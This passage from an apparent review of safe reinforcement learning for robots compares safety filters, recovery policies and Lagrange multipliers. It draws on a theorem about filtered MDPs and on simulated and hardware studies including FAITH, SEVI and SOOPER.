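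## Does filtering lower the best attainable performance, and is a multiplier still needed?

Oh and colleagues think it is a misconception that a safety filter lowers the best performance a robot can reach. Many researchers assume it does because the filter takes options away from the robot. Oh and colleagues suspect that this assumption persisted because nobody had disproved it. Some of the evidence for it comes from filters added to policies trained without them. Such a policy can keep proposing unsafe actions, and the robot then oscillates as the filter repeatedly overrides it.

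Suppose a pillar stands between the sanding arm and its panel. A task policy trained in an empty room drives straight at the pillar, and the filter stops the base in front of it. Each correction is as small as possible, but together they leave the arm stuck. A policy that trains behind the filter gets no reward for waiting at the pillar, so training favors finding a way around it. Oh and colleagues' theorem covers policies that train and run behind the same filter.

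### A filter that intervenes only when it must

The theorem concerns a stricter problem than the usual constrained MDP. The robot must maximise its expected return while keeping the probability of ever entering a failure state at zero.

Let $\Omega^*$ be the set of all states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. For example, if the arm's base can brake at 1 m/s², $\Omega^*$ contains every position and speed from which full braking stops it at least 0.2 m from the wall. An action is safe if every state that could follow it is in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of safe actions in state $s$. Oh et al. proved that no policy can guarantee safety from a state outside $\Omega^*$.

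A perfect filter $\phi$ turns each proposed action into an executed one and meets two conditions in every state in $\Omega^*$:

$$\phi(s,a)\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)\;\text{ for every } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\;\text{ if } a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

It therefore intervenes only when an action could take the robot out of $\Omega^*$. The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so full braking and the smallest possible correction both satisfy it.

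### Why the best return survives

The filtered MDP is the decision problem the task policy faces when the filter counts as part of the environment. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

In this problem the learner may propose anything. In the original problem, the best safe policy has to choose from $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$. But a perfect filter outputs only safe actions, and it can output all of them, because it leaves each one unchanged when the policy proposes it. Both searches therefore cover the same executed actions:

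$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}=\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}.$$

In each problem, the optimal value function $V$ equals its own side of this equation in every state. With a discount below 1 and bounded rewards, only one bounded function does so, and therefore the two problems have the same $V$. A policy's return in the filtered MDP is also the return the robot gets when it runs that policy through the filter. So if a learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered MDP, the filtered robot's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return.

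The theorem also shows that the robot stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever actions the learner proposes, and that an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP, because the filtered MDP is itself of that type.

Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with a filter, but they did not compare the best policy attainable with a filter to the best safe policy. The theorem makes that comparison for perfect filters. For a filter that is safe and fixed but too restrictive, the same argument guarantees only the best policy among those the filter permits.

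The CBF filter from the earlier example can lower the best attainable performance. Suppose the base follows velocity commands immediately and the policy commands 1.0 m/s toward the wall. At that speed, travelling from 0.7 m to 0.25 m from the wall takes 0.45 seconds. With $\alpha=2$, the filter slows the base throughout the approach, so the same trip takes about 1.15 seconds, and training the policy further cannot remove the extra 0.7 seconds.

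### The tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall.

They trained a fallback policy and a safety value function and built two filters from them. The value filter switches to the fallback policy when the learned value indicates danger. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy for up to 100 steps, and accepts the action only if the car nearly stops without a violation.

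Each method had five training runs. SAC with the rollout filter had no violations in 100,000 steps of Goal or 150,000 steps of Circle. With the value filter, it had some violations, but fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of both baselines. On Circle, SAC with the rollout filter had a significantly higher return than unfiltered SAC.

In that last result, unfiltered SAC must have settled on a worse policy than it could have found, because a learner without a filter can choose safe actions too. The tests therefore show that filtering helped SAC learn, but the filter can't have raised the best attainable return. The tests are consistent with the theorem, but they can't confirm it without a known optimum for comparison.

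The comparison also leaves out the safety policy's earlier training, which ran for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the main training. The count of zero therefore excludes any crashes in that stage. Neither baseline had a Lagrange multiplier. CPO's networks were also smaller, with 64 units per layer against 256, and it needed far more steps to converge. When Oh and colleagues let it continue, its return on Goal eventually matched the others.

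### Which assumptions hold for real mechanisms?

The proof assumes that the filter is perfect, that the filter and dynamics don't change during learning, and that episodes start in $\Omega^*$. The table compares four mechanisms against the requirements on the filter.

| Mechanism | Blocks every unsafe action? | Passes every safe action? | Stays fixed during learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF filter | Yes, with a valid barrier, an accurate model and fast updates | Usually not | Yes |
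| Backup CBF | Yes, under the same conditions | Usually not | Yes, if the backup policy is fixed |
| Rollout filter | Yes, if the simulation is accurate | Only if the fallback policy can then stop the robot in time | Yes |
| Recovery RL | No | No | No |

Recovery RL fails all three. Its critic can score a certain violation below the threshold if the violation is several steps away, so an unsafe proposal passes. The critic can also block a safe proposal, because it scores what the current composite policy would do next. If the recovery policy is poor, the critic can rate a state as unsafe even though a better policy could escape it.

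The filtered MDP also changes as the safety critic and recovery policy keep training. Freezing them would prevent this, but the learner could then converge only to the best policy available under a flawed filter. Thananjeyan and colleagues expect guarantees like those of earlier control methods only if the dynamics and a robust safe set are known.

Arranging a safe start is easier than handling disturbances, since someone can park the arm well away from the wall. A safe action must keep the robot in $\Omega^*$ after every possible disturbance. If a passer-by might push the base by up to 5 cm, $\Omega^*$ must leave room for that push. If pushes have no upper limit, $\Omega^*$ may be empty, in which case no perfect filter exists.

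### The best return and the time it takes to reach it

The theorem describes the return a learner can approach but not how many steps that takes, and Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work. In their tests, the rollout filter sped up learning substantially on Circle, where fast driving brings the car close to the wall. It made less difference on Goal, probably because the shortest path often avoids the obstacles.

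A filter can also slow learning or stop it short of the optimum, through action aliasing. Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with a critic for a single state of a simulated quadrotor. They adjusted an action 50 times in the direction the critic rated higher. Without a filter, the action reached the optimum, which was safe. With the filter as part of the environment, the critic was nearly flat outside the safe set, so the action never entered it. Even after the filter corrected the action, the quadrotor would have executed a worse one than the best safe action.

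This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the optimum was still available even though training by gradient steps didn't reach it. The convergence result requires enough exploration and covers only algorithms with their own convergence proof, such as Q-learning with a table of values. Deep networks trained for a few hours on a robot usually have no such proof.

### FAITH: a learned filter for a humanoid

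Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, replaced the perfect filter with a learned approximation that also works when no safe action exists. They define a harm function $h(s)$, which is positive in unsafe states and larger for worse violations. (Barrier functions use the opposite sign.) The safety critic estimates the lowest peak harm that any policy could achieve after an action:

$$Q_h(s,a)=\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

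If this value is zero or less, the robot can still stay safe. Unlike the critic in Recovery RL, the ideal value doesn't depend on the current policy, so its target stays fixed while the task policy learns. In practice, a backup policy approximates the minimum and training adds a discount, so the estimate doesn't guarantee safety.

A second network is the filter. It reads the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction, which training adjusts to minimise

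$$\|a^{\text{exec}}-a^{\text{prop}}\|^2+\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;Q_h(s,a^{\text{exec}})+\delta\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin. The weight $\kappa$ grows during training up to a large preset maximum. It doesn't respond to measured cost, so it is not a Lagrange multiplier, and FAITH is not a true hybrid.

Zhang and colleagues train the task policy with PPO on its proposed actions and the unmodified task reward. They hold the filter fixed during each policy update but keep training it between updates. They store earlier unsafe experience so that the critic doesn't forget it, and sometimes let the backup policy act to gather more data, but PPO never trains on those runs. They apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to the ideal version of this arrangement, and say that the theorem doesn't cover the learned filter.

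When no safe action exists, a strict filter has no solution. FAITH's filter still minimises the same expression, and a large $\kappa$ pushes it towards the least harmful action. If the loss is perfectly minimised, the chosen action's predicted peak harm exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the squared width of the action range divided by $\kappa$. For actions between $-1$ and 1 and a $\kappa$ of 100, the excess is at most 0.04.

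Suppose the sanding arm's base is 0.6 m from the wall and approaching it at 1.0 m/s. Full braking stops the base 0.1 m from the wall, which is 0.1 m past the limit, while half braking lets it hit the wall. The filter should therefore brake fully, even though every option breaks the constraint.

Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on a problem for which they could calculate the best safe controller exactly. A point mass had to stay within one unit of the centre of a line, but the reward was highest two units from the centre. The table shows average returns, where higher is better, and the share of safe episodes.

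| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained behind an exact barrier | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH without training the task policy through the filter | −230.45 | 97.52% |
| PPO trained behind a simplified, cautious barrier | −241.39 | 99.95% |

This checks the theorem's conclusion more directly than the Safety Gymnasium tests do. An accurate filter barely lowered the return, and FAITH's learned filter lowered it by about 0.6%. The simplified barrier, which ignored the limit on acceleration, lowered it by about 10%. The fourth row shows how much of the return depends on training behind the filter.

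RCRL is a primal-dual method that adjusts a policy and a multiplier together, and the multiplier can vary by state. On the point mass, its results varied widely across three training runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the interaction between policy and multiplier may be unstable. On a circle-driving task in Safety Gym, FAITH was safe in every test episode, while RCRL and the other baselines all had violations. RCRL used its multiplier to enforce a hard constraint, so the comparison provides no evidence about multipliers that control an average soft cost.

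FAITH still requires choosing a safety weight. With a quarter of the usual maximum for $\kappa$, only 0.01% of the point mass's episodes were safe, while with half or double the usual maximum, safety stayed at or near 100%. The weight is now in the filter's objective instead of the task policy's, and its exact value appears to matter less there as long as it is large.

The largest test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, which had to follow walking commands while keeping its whole body out of a protected region. Over 4,096 episodes, the robot filtered with FAITH was safe in 99.95% and earned an average return of 2,365, or 97% of the 2,428 earned by a policy with no filter. The unfiltered policy was safe in only 80.37% of episodes.

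A hand-designed barrier came close to FAITH. At one setting, 99.71% of its episodes were safe, or about 12 unsafe episodes against 2 for FAITH, and its return was 2,362. The barrier corrected a policy that had trained without it, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the filter from the benefit of training with one. Zhang and colleagues left the primal-dual method out of the humanoid tests because it performed poorly, so FAITH's 99.95% wasn't measured against a multiplier.

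In a harder task, a push at the start could make a violation hard or impossible to avoid. FAITH was safe in 85.45% of episodes and the best barrier setting in 84.52%. FAITH had a lower return, 80 compared with 115.5, because the robot sometimes fell away from the protected region instead of keeping its balance. In episodes where every method failed, FAITH's average peak penetration was 0.153, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 for the barriers, a small difference relative to the variation between episodes.

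Zhang and colleagues also ran the policies on a physical G1, which recovered from a light push and fell away from a row of boxes after a strong push. These demonstrations are qualitative, and the paper reports no failure rates for them.

### The case for separate objectives

Zhang et al. and Thananjeyan et al. object to putting safety and reward in one objective because the two can conflict. A small safety weight permits violations, while a large one makes the policy too conservative. An adaptive multiplier removes the need to choose a weight but makes training less stable. If a filter already handles safety, the task policy can be trained with any standard algorithm to maximize reward alone. Engineers can also reuse one filter for many tasks, as long as the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

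*Turning Safety into Competence* provides further evidence from a simulated game between two four-legged robots. In the symmetric version, each robot tries to reach the other's line first, while in the asymmetric version one attacks and the other defends. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The paper compares policies trained behind a learned filter with PPO-Lagrangian, both alone and with the same filter added after training. The figures are averages over five training runs.

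| Training | Symmetric: wins | Symmetric: safe | Asymmetric: wins | Asymmetric: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no filter | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, the late filter made the Lagrangian policy as safe as its rival but barely more competitive. In the asymmetric game, the filter lowered the win rate. The Lagrangian policy often proposed unsafe actions, and the filter's corrections disrupted its play.

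This is strong evidence for training behind the filter but weaker evidence against a multiplier, because the comparison doesn't include a Lagrangian policy that also trains behind the filter. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the joint objective and how much from adding the filter too late.

### The case for a policy that knows about cost

A task policy that is penalized for unsafe proposals should trigger fewer interventions. Supporters of separation reply that interventions already lower reward when they interrupt the task, so a policy trained behind the filter learns to avoid them. This works for the pillar, where the arm gets stuck. It doesn't work when relying on the filter leaves reward unchanged, as when the arm proposes 1.0 m/s and moves at the best available speed of 0.6 m/s. That reliance matters only if the filter might fail.

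The two positions conflict less than they seem. A penalty on corrections changes the learner's objective, but by the definition of a perfect filter, it doesn't lower the best attainable task return. The best policy can propose the safe actions directly, so it never incurs the penalty.

Exploration noise, however, can cause the penalty to reduce the reward the learner earns. If the arm draws its speed from a bell curve centred on the 0.6 m/s limit, half its proposals exceed the limit and incur a penalty, so the learner may lower its average speed. A moderate penalty therefore makes sense where the filter might fail, but its benefit is doubtful where the filter is reliable and always on.

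Soft harms, such as tool wear, are a stronger reason to keep a penalty in the task policy's objective. A filter that keeps the arm off the wall doesn't train the task policy to reduce wear on its sanding tool. In *FAITH*, Zhang and colleagues removed the hard constraint from the task policy's objective, but the humanoid's task reward still includes fixed penalties for slipping feet and for contact forces, with higher weights on the head and hands. A fixed weight is enough if someone knows the right value. If the owner instead knows how much wear is acceptable, an adaptive multiplier can search for the weight.

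### A soft budget behind a fixed filter

Oh and colleagues' definitions suggest how the two parts could fit together. What follows is an inference from their work, which doesn't consider soft budgets. Give the filtered MDP a cost for each executed action,

$$c_\phi(s,a)=c(s,\phi(s,a)),$$

and require its expected total to stay within $d$. If the filter is fixed, then the dynamics, reward and cost are fixed too, and the result is an ordinary constrained MDP. A standard Lagrangian learner can treat the filter as part of the environment.

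If the filter is also perfect, the best policy within budget in the filtered MDP achieves the same return as the best policy that is always safe and keeps to the budget. This is because every policy behind the filter has the same return and cost as the safe policy the robot actually executes, and the learner can still choose any safe policy. This supports the division of labour suggested earlier for the sanding arm.

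The budget has to be achievable inside the safe set, or the multiplier will rise without limit. If the filter keeps learning, the cost of the same proposed action can change from week to week, and the multiplier has to adjust.

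## What happened when robots were trained this way on hardware?

The physical demonstrations of CBF-RL, the Crazyflie quadrotor and FAITH all used policies that had finished training in simulation, so they don't show whether a safety mechanism can protect a robot while it explores. Testing that requires the task policy to learn from data the physical robot collects, as in Recovery RL's trials on a surgical arm. At least five other studies have trained robots this way, and only the oldest gave the task policy a Lagrange multiplier for safety.

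### A quadruped that paid for leaning

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) taught a Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kg, to walk without simulated data. In an earlier walking project, people had to step in hundreds of times during a single training run. Ha and colleagues wanted to remove most of that work, so they needed a way to keep the robot inside its training area and deal with falls.

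The robot learned separate policies for walking forward and backward so that it could stay in the training area. Before each episode, a scheduler chose whichever direction pointed towards the centre, so if one policy carried the robot to the edge, the other could bring it back. An episode ended early if the robot was near the edge and heading for it.

To reduce falls, they put a limit on how far the torso could tilt. For a pitch angle $p$ and a roll angle $r$, the safety margin was

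$$f=\min\big(15^\circ-|p|,\;30^\circ-|r|\big).$$

A second critic, $S$, estimated the future sum of this margin, and the task policy maximised $Q_R+\lambda S$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rose when the average margin was negative and fell when it was positive. An upright robot has a positive margin, so $\lambda$ could fall again, which it could not do with a budget of zero.

However, upright steps can then offset steep tilts. When roll is small, three steps at a pitch of 5° have a margin of 10° each, and one step at 45° has a margin of −30°. The average margin is zero, so the multiplier doesn't change, even though a robot pitched at 45° has probably begun to fall.

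After a fall, a hand-designed controller stood the robot up again, which took more than 12 seconds, longer than an episode. The system therefore combined a multiplier with a reset controller, but it was not quite a true hybrid, because no safety mechanism replaced dangerous actions before the robot carried them out. A filter smoothed the motor commands to reduce wear, but it did not check whether they were dangerous.

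On flat ground, the robot learned to walk in both directions in about 1.5 hours. Two of the three runs needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets after the robot got stuck in a corner. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats. People had to reset the robot 20 to 30 times on these surfaces, which Ha and colleagues attribute mainly to the smaller training areas.

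The number of manual resets reflects the scheduler and the stand-up controller more than the multiplier. Ha and colleagues published fall counts only for simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times with the multiplier and over 100 times with no penalty for tilting. It fell even fewer times with a fixed penalty at the best weight, but finding that weight on a physical robot would take more training runs and cause more falls.

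### Taking over before the fall

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022, a different team from the one behind CBF-RL) used no multiplier and tried to prevent each fall directly. Their robot was the Unitree A1, a 12.7 kg quadruped. They defined a safety trigger set of states in which the robot is close to falling but can still recover. A recovery policy took control from the task policy if the torso was lower than 0.2 m or higher than 0.3 m, tilted by more than about 15° in roll or pitch, or moved sideways or rolled too fast. On the Minitaur, too much tilt had instead lowered the learner's score.

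The recovery policy on the physical robot was a model predictive controller, which plans the forces on the legs using a simplified model of the body. Yang and colleagues tuned it in simulation, and it worked better on the real robot than a recovery network trained in simulation, possibly because it had fewer parameters that could be wrong.

In the full method, the computer also predicts what the task policy would do next, and returns control to it only if the robot would stay out of the trigger set. This prevents rapid switching between the two policies. On a simulated task that required a narrow gait, looking 20 steps ahead (0.32 seconds) reduced falls from 551 to 204. The prediction took too much computation for the physical robot, so the recovery policy there kept control for one second at a time. The hardware experiments therefore didn't test the prediction step.

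The A1 learned three skills:

- It learned to walk using less energy in 45 minutes, without falling. The final gait used 34% less energy than its standard trot.
- It learned a "catwalk" with its feet close together in 29 minutes, also without falling.
- It practised balancing on two diagonal legs for 28 minutes, starting from a policy trained in simulation. It fell four times, according to Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*.

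The robot walked back to its starting position by itself after each episode, and the two walking tasks needed no manual resets.

The recovery policy's share of the steps shows how much the task policy had learned. In the energy task, it fell from 20% to almost zero. In the balance task, it fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so even at the end of training, the task policy controlled the robot only about a third of the time. The low number of falls in that task was due more to the recovery policy than to learning.

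On the A1, Yang and colleagues tested only one other safe method, Recovery RL, and only on the catwalk, up to the first policy update. Neither method had any falls, but the recovery policy controlled the robot for 75.6% of the steps with Recovery RL and 6.8% with the new method. Yang and colleagues had pretrained Recovery RL's critic in simulation on a policy that sought out violations, and they attribute Recovery RL's caution to this. In the surgical-robot trials, the critic learned from violations on the real arm, so the A1 comparison is weak evidence of how Recovery RL performs with good offline data. Yang and colleagues left out their other baselines because these couldn't complete the ten episodes needed for one update without falling.

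### Predicting failures a few steps ahead

By 2026, researchers were applying the same idea to robot arms that had already learned a task from demonstrations and needed further practice. Li and colleagues gave a Franka Emika Panda arm three tasks: pushing a fragile object past a wall, pushing an object while a person moved an obstacle around, and knocking a ball towards a target on uneven turf without letting it leave the area.

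Before the arm trained by itself, people spent 30 to 60 minutes per task controlling it remotely to record successes, failures and escapes from near-failures. A task policy, a recovery policy and a world model were trained on these recordings. The arm then practised each task for 50 episodes, during which only the task policy and its value network kept learning.

The world model predicts how the robot's observations will change and whether each step will be a failure. To check a proposed action, the computer simulates the task policy for the next $H$ steps and calculates

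$$C_H=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}\,P(\text{failure at step }k).$$

If the result is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. In simulation, replacing the world model with a critic like Recovery RL's raised the number of failed episodes by 92% on the ball task. On a task with an obstacle, it raised the number by only 14%, less than the variation between runs.

On the physical arm, Li and colleagues compared their method with Uni-O4, the algorithm they built it on, which lacks the safety components. They reported a 73.1% reduction in failures, counting failing steps rather than failed episodes. A ball that stays out of bounds for several steps can count as several failures, so the figure doesn't mean that people had to reset the scene 73.1% less often.

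Li and colleagues also report an 11.3% improvement in performance over their own policy's score before online training. Uni-O4 improved by 15.0% on the same measure. The table shows the average returns.

| Task | Uni-O4, before | Uni-O4, after | With recovery, before | With recovery, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile object and wall | 343 | 369 | 350 | 364 |
| Moving obstacle | 263 | 308 | 321 | 385 |
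| Ball on turf | 513 | 616 | 579 | 639 |

The version with recovery finished ahead on two of the three tasks, but it had also started ahead on all three, so the results don't show that recovery made learning faster. They do support the claim that recovery reduced failures without much harm to performance.

Li and colleagues tested Lagrangian methods only in simulation, where they used PPO-Lagrangian to improve the same pretrained policies. Its final returns on four tasks were between 269 and 544, compared with 1,227 to 4,594 for their own method. They suggest that the constrained objective pulls the policy away from what it learned in pretraining. For PPO-Lagrangian, the comparison lists only returns, so it doesn't show which method was safer.

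### Taking over when the critic is unsure

World models and ordinary safety critics can both be wrong about situations that their recordings don't cover. Shithil and Liu addressed this in *SEVI*, which compared six methods for training a Franka Research 3 robot arm to plug in a USB connector. The training took 54 hours in total.

Their critic outputs four numbers for each state and action. One of them, $m$, gives the predicted risk on a log-odds scale. The other three, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, describe how well the training data support that prediction. The uncertainty is

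$$\sigma^2=\frac{\beta}{\nu\,(\alpha-1)}.$$

A larger $\nu$ means more evidence. If $\beta=0.9$ and $\alpha=3$, the uncertainty is 0.45 with $\nu=1$ and 0.09 with $\nu=5$. In the USB task, the recovery policy took over if the predicted risk reached 0.65 or the uncertainty reached 0.45, so an action with a predicted risk of 0.5 would go ahead with $\nu=5$ but not with $\nu=1$. During training, a penalty applies when the critic assigns strong evidence to predictions that turn out to be wrong.

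Shithil and Liu tested whether the critic's uncertainty measures a lack of data. They recorded 200 failures in which the connector jammed between two video ports, then trained the critic on 10%, 50% or all of them. Its uncertainty about new failures in the same place fell as the amount of training data increased.

Most of the new critic's advantage over an ordinary one came from the uncertainty check. SERL, the same learner without any takeovers, averaged 56 unsafe events per session. The average was 35 with an ordinary critic and 32 with the new critic when it could trigger recovery only on predicted risk. With the uncertainty check added, the new critic's average fell to 15, and the final success rate rose from 66% to 83%. The pattern was the same for two kinds of recovery, one that backed away after an unwanted contact and one that freed a stuck connector.

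For the sanding arm, this check would help with unrecorded dangers, such as a clamp left in an unusual place. An ordinary critic might give the clamp a low risk score merely because nothing in its data resembles it. But too much caution in unfamiliar states would stop the arm from exploring them and collecting the data the critic needs to learn. On the USB task, the thresholds struck a workable balance between caution and exploration. Shithil and Liu plot the share of steps with an intervention for only one run, in which it fell as the task policy improved.

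### Keeping a running account of cost

These takeovers all aim to prevent individual failures, not to keep total cost within a budget for the whole episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that enforces such a budget through takeovers, without a multiplier. SOOPER keeps a running total of the cost.

SOOPER starts with a prior policy, a cautious policy from simulation or recorded data that should keep within the budget. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if the robot took the action and then switched to the prior policy. The task policy's action goes ahead only if

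$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{k}c_k+\gamma^{t}\,Q_C(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action. Suppose the sanding arm has a budget of 25, ignoring the discount, and has used 12. A hard press followed by cautious sanding would bring the total to at most 21, so the arm can press hard. Later, when it has used 18, the same sequence could bring the total to as much as 27, so the prior policy takes over and presses more gently. A fixed cap on force would have blocked both hard presses or neither.

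The estimate is pessimistic because it adds cost wherever a set of learned models predict different outcomes. As the robot gathers data, the predictions match more often and the task policy gets more freedom.

The task policy learns inside the same models, where its mistakes cause no damage. A simulated run ends when the prior policy would take over, and the task policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The task policy therefore avoids takeovers only when it can do better itself. This removes the need to choose a penalty for interventions, which SAILR requires.

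Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. Their proof assumes a safe prior policy, a well-calibrated measure of the models' uncertainty, and dynamics that are regular enough to learn. The guarantee covers expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the budget.

Researchers tested SOOPER on a fast remote-controlled car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator, and training continued on the real car. Over five runs, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout, and the final reward was about twice that of the prior policy. The car may still have hit tyres, because the budget limits total cost rather than forbidding each collision.

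The physical test compared SOOPER only with its own starting policy. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues also tested a primal-dual method, which uses a multiplier, with the same prior policy. SOOPER stayed within its limits in all five tasks where the real dynamics differed from those in pretraining. It matched or beat the other methods wherever they also satisfied the constraint.

SOOPER weakens the case for using a Lagrange multiplier to handle soft costs, because it shows that a mechanism can enforce an episode's cost budget one action at a time. But SOOPER needs a safe policy to start from and a usable prediction of future cost. For a soft cost such as tool wear, a multiplier may still be easier to use, as long as exceeding the budget early in training does little harm.

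### Which actions the learners stored

The hardware studies also differed in what they recorded when another controller took over. Yang and colleagues stored the action that the task policy had proposed and subtracted 1 from the reward for each step under recovery. *SafeExplorer* later adapted this rule for its baseline with relabelling and a fixed penalty, which fell about 55,000 times on the simulated Ant. The A1 did much better, which suggests that having a reliable recovery controller matters more than the storage rule, although the robots, tasks and amount of training were very different.

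Li and colleagues' algorithm includes the recovery policy's actions in PPO's training data, which biases the on-policy gradient, as in the example of the filtered speed of 0.6 m/s. They argue that replacing risky actions with safer ones improves learning. Their proof assumes that safe actions have a higher advantage and that the recovery policy usually picks safe ones. These assumptions imply that the executed actions are better on average, but not that PPO's update remains correct. The policy may have learned by imitating good recovery actions, and imitation helped in *SafeExplorer*. The hardware experiments had 50 episodes per task and no version that stored the data differently, so their results can't separate any benefit from imitation from the effect of the bias.

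Shithil and Liu stored the executed transition too, but their learner was off-policy, so it could learn from actions chosen by another controller. Its critic still received no direct data on what rejected actions would have led to. The falling intervention rate suggests that the policy learned to propose safer actions anyway.

### What the comparison can bear

The table includes the studies that only ran a finished policy on a robot, to separate them from those that trained on one.

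| Study | Robot | Training on the robot | Result on the robot | Compared on the robot with | Multiplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | Minitaur quadruped | 1.5 hours on flat ground, three runs; 5.5 hours on a mattress; 4.5 hours on doormats | 0, 0 and 2 manual resets on flat ground; 20 to 30 on the other surfaces | Published figures from an earlier project | Yes, on torso tilt |
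| Recovery RL | da Vinci surgical arm | Three runs per method | About 3 times the next best ratio of successes to violations | A Lagrangian method and an unconstrained learner | Only in the baseline |
| Yang and colleagues | Unitree A1 quadruped | 45, 29 and 28 minutes | 0, 0 and 4 falls | Recovery RL, for one policy update | No |
| Li and colleagues | Franka Panda arm | 50 episodes for each of three tasks | 73.1% fewer failing steps | Uni-O4 | No |
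| Shithil and Liu | Franka Research 3 arm | Three 3-hour sessions per method | 15 unsafe events per session | Two unprotected learners, a fixed penalty, and recovery based on risk alone | No |
| Wendl and colleagues | Remote-controlled car | Five runs | Average cost within budget, about twice the starting reward | Its own starting policy | No |
| CBF-RL | Unitree G1 humanoid | None | Climbed stairs and avoided obstacles | A policy trained without the filter or barrier reward | No |
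| Quadrotor study | Crazyflie 2.0 | None | Average return of 316 out of 375 | Policies trained without a filter | No |
| FAITH | Unitree G1 humanoid | None | Recovered from a light push and fell away from boxes after a strong one | No measured comparison | No |

Most of these samples are too small to establish a low failure rate. The A1 did not fall in 74 minutes of walking practice, but if falls happen at a constant rate, that result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 2.4 falls per hour. The USB study gives a firmer result because unsafe events were common. They dropped from 35 to 15 per session, a difference much larger than the standard deviations of 3 and 4, although the study had only three sessions for each method and covered one task on one type of arm.

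The studies also count violations differently. Suppose a robot pushes an object out of bounds and the episode continues for two seconds at five steps per second. Li and colleagues could count this as ten failures. Shithil and Liu would count it as one, because they treat a continuous failure as a single event. Ha and colleagues' main measure would include it only if a person had to reset the robot. SEVI's drop from 56 events to 15 is also a reduction of about 73%, but that doesn't mean the two methods are equally effective.

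The counts leave out failures that happened before training began. Shithil and Liu set their thresholds using 50 failed attempts, more than the 45 or so unsafe events in SEVI's three training sessions combined. Li and colleagues spent 10 to 20 minutes per task steering the arm into failures. Yang and colleagues tuned the A1's trigger set on the real robot while a random policy controlled it, and they don't report how often the robot fell. Someone who plans to train a robot only once should include these earlier failures in the total.

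The largest gap is the lack of a comparison that measures what each part contributes, which would require training the same robot with a multiplier alone, with intervention alone, and with both. Recovery RL's trials compared intervention with a multiplier but didn't combine them. Ha and colleagues used a multiplier on the real Minitaur but didn't train it there without one. In *SEVI*, the penalty on violations was fixed. None of the studies in the table trained a physical robot with a true hybrid, which would combine an adaptive multiplier with a mechanism that replaces dangerous actions.
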